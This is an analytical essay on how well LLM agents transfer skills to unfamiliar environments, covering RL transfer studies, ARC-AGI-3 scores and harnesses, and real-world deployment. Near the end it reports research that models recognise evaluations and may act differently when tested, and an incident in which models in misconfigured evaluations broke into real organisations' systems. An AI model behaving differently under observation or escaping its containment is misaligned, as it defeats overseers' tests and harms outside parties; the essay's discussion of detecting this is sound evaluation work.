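Researchers who train a model themselves know more about what it has practised. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, published in March, used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned rewards. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in one environment at a time and tested them in all five:

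- WebShop, an online shop
- SearchQA, questions to answer with a search engine
- TextCraft, a text version of crafting items in Minecraft
- ALFWorld, household chores described in text
- BabyAI, a simple grid world

These are the 7B model's average scores, out of 100, over eight attempts at each task:

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
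| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

Training raised the score by 41 points on average in the training environment and by 3.4 points in the others. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

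Individual results vary widely around the average of 3.4 points. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points, but training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2, so transfer between two environments can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. Xi and colleagues attribute the 18-point gain to better search queries, since the untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search bar.

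Training on BabyAI lowered the agent's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. This is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes an agent worse at another. Xi and colleagues point out that BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. They think the agent came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. Consistent with this explanation, adding BabyAI training after TextCraft training lowered the WebShop score from 38.30 to 23.0.

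After the same BabyAI training, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36, while its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50. If dependence on the list caused the 7B model's loss, it is unclear why the 3B model gained on WebShop. Training both models in a version of BabyAI without the list would test this explanation directly. Repeating the training would also help, because the eight attempts per task measure how much one trained model's answers vary but don't measure variation between training runs.

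### Adding irrelevant detail to the training environment

Another study of reinforcement learning found losses where Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (January 2026), Liu, Guan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in ALFWorld, WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. ALFWorld training lowered the WebShop success rate from 34.4% to 15.2%, whereas in Xi and colleagues' study it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 28.59 to 34.31. The studies used different models and starting points, so the distance between two environments alone does not predict how training in one will affect the other.

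Liu and colleagues compared four training environments to see which least reduced performance in other environments. Sokoban and SciWorld did, and both combine long descriptions of the current state with tasks that take many steps. The abstract Sokoban puzzle preserved performance better than ALFWorld's realistic chores, so realism mattered less than one might expect. But with only four environments, many other features could produce the same ranking, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence indicative.

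They therefore added irrelevant text, such as the colour of a wall, to the state descriptions in half of the training runs, and left the goals, actions and rewards unchanged. They started from two versions of the model. Version 1 had brief training in WebShop, and version 2 had also learned from example runs in ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld. The table averages the published success rates over the environments where the agent did not receive the reinforcement learning being tested. The version 1 rows leave out SciWorld, where that model almost never succeeded.

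| Version | Trained in | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 14.6% | 17.5% |
| 1 | WebShop | 19.2% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| 1 | Sokoban | 30.1% | 17.8% | 23.0% |
| 2 | ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| 2 | WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| 2 | Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

In all six comparisons, added detail recovered some but not all of the loss. The published relative gains look more impressive, but only the version 2 gains match the success rates. For version 1, the paper's table lists gains of 32.6%, 35.5% and 42.5%, while applying its formula to the success rates gives about 20%, 22% and 30%.

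Liu and colleagues conclude that richer state information causes better transfer. Their experiment is stronger evidence than the ranking, because it changed the descriptions and kept the tasks the same. But the added text made the descriptions both longer and more varied, and the variety alone might stop an agent from memorising fixed patterns. Adding the same irrelevant sentences every time would separate the effect of length from the effect of variety. One of their suggested additions puts a random WebShop page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room. If they trained the ALFWorld agents that way, WebShop was not a wholly unseen environment for those agents.

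Sometimes only the format of a new setting is unfamiliar to the model. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity to measure how well Qwen2.5-1.5B predicts the text that describes a state. Random guessing among the seven symbols on a Sokoban board gives a perplexity of 7. The model's perplexity was 163.9, far worse than guessing, compared with 6.0 for ALFWorld's plain English. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in words lowered it to 19.6, and the success rate after reinforcement learning rose from 25.6% to 52.7%. Much of the model's trouble with Sokoban therefore came from reading the board. Low perplexity is weaker evidence that a model is familiar with an environment, because ordinary English is easy to predict anywhere.

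Chen and colleagues also found that training in an unfamiliar environment can narrow what an agent is able to do. Ordinary reinforcement learning in Sokoban raised the same model's single-attempt success rate from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts from 47.3% to 34.0%. An evaluator who reported only the single-attempt rate would have missed this decline.

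### ARC-AGI-3: games with no instructions

Frontier companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders who want to test transfer have to build tasks the models are unlikely to have seen. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 original games made for this purpose. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of the world would help little.

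The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration. It uses 55 semi-private games to test models through their companies' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It keeps another 55 games fully private for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less on them.

Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore follows from how the games were selected, and does not show that a typical person would solve every game.

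The score also measures efficiency. If a person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the level earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the upper-median result among the people who completed the level. Later levels carry more weight: in a five-level game, they count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total. An agent that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A score of 30% therefore does not mean that the agent finished 30% of the games.

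A low score could reflect trouble with seeing the grid, finding the rules or acting on them. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, includes a side experiment that imitates five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. The match is rough because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all but one of the benchmark's own games when it was given the true rules. In the games it beat, finding the rules must therefore account for much of any difficulty it had without help.

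### A harness that worked in one new game and failed in another

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

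The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that gains from such harnesses on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's news report on the launch, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, likewise contrasts a known game with an unfamiliar one. But TR87, the game on which the harness succeeded, was not one of the three games the researchers had worked from. By the paper's account, then, the harness transferred to one new game and failed on another, which is better evidence of uneven transfer than of none. Averaging the two scores, to about 49%, would hide that difference.

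Knowledge of the particular games can greatly raise a score. A harness that replays human solutions gets 100% on the public set. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, an entry built with as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3% on the public games, and a general-purpose harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2%. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports that coding agents got near-perfect results on the same 25 games, and says this shows saturation of the public set only. The researchers hid the benchmark's name from the agents but acknowledge that a model might still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves.

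### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

At launch in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the best frontier score on the hidden semi-private games, 0.50% under the April scoring rules. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in the foundation's Standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

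The models may have become better at working out unfamiliar rules, or their developers may have trained them on similar games. ARC Prize credits Opus 5 with strong logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and reports results from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a Witness game built on common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though he can't determine from his benchmark what data Anthropic used.

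This kind of practice has a precedent. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the prompt contained grids of numbers and never mentioned colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

Even if a company did train on lookalikes, its model still had to work out the rules of hidden games, so a score of 62.7% is real evidence of transfer. But the test was probably less new to the models than it had been in March, when both the format and the rules were unfamiliar. By September, a model could have trained on the format for months, so only the rules were certain to be new.

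### Two Astra scores on one day

ARC Prize published a second result for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 99.9% on the same semi-private games. The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between turns. In the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
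|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The adapter added 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none in the adapter, so an evaluator who tested only one harness and assumed effort had the same effect in the other would have been wrong.

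Both scores measure transfer to hidden games, since neither harness contains knowledge of them. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet rejects harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, and the adapter score is closer to what a customer using those settings would get.

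Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. OpenAI claims 38.3% for Sol with similar memory features switched on. That is almost five times 7.8%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports only a tripling in its title, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games and not be comparable.

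In the adapter at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not claim that this makes Astra generally intelligent. ARC Prize's games are small and predictable, and each has a definite way to win. Calls from an airline's customers lack these features, so the airline would learn little from the score about how well Astra would handle them.

### From tests to use

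Real use changes the users, the stakes and the standard of success all at once. *Lost in Simulation* compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench's retail tasks and found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones, so an evaluator can't correct for simulation by subtracting a fixed number of points.

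Trials with people need to be large. Suppose the airline agent completes 60% of requests from simulated customers and 52% from human ones, with 200 conversations of each kind. The 8-point gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. Detecting a true gap of that size reliably would take about 600 conversations of each kind.

Code written by AI agents has to meet a higher standard in real projects than in most tests. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real programming tasks. About 38% of the results passed the automated tests, but reviewers judged none of them ready to merge without changes, because of problems such as missing documentation, thin tests and poor code quality. Later models are much stronger, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the reason for it remains. Automated tests check whether the code works, while maintainers also need code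 they can understand and change later. Similarly, an airline agent might make the correct database entry but take forty minutes of the customer's time to do it.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

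Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does. To check this, an evaluator can run the same booking with and without obvious signs of a test, such as a customer called John Doe or a database with only three flights. If the agent checks the fare rules less often when those signs are gone, its test scores overstate its performance in real use. Searching the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested is a weaker check, because it misses any recognition that the agent does not write down. Finding no difference between the two versions is also only weak evidence that recognition has no effect, since the agent may have recognised both as tests.

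A trial with real customers avoids the artificial signs, and the airline can limit the harm by starting small. At first, the agent proposes each change and staff decide whether to make it. The airline then lets the agent handle a random share of simple calls alone and compares them with similar calls that staff handled. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let its models break into the systems of three real organisations, so evaluators must check containment before any live trial. The airline must confirm that the agent's account can change only the bookings in the trial and cannot issue refunds above a set limit.
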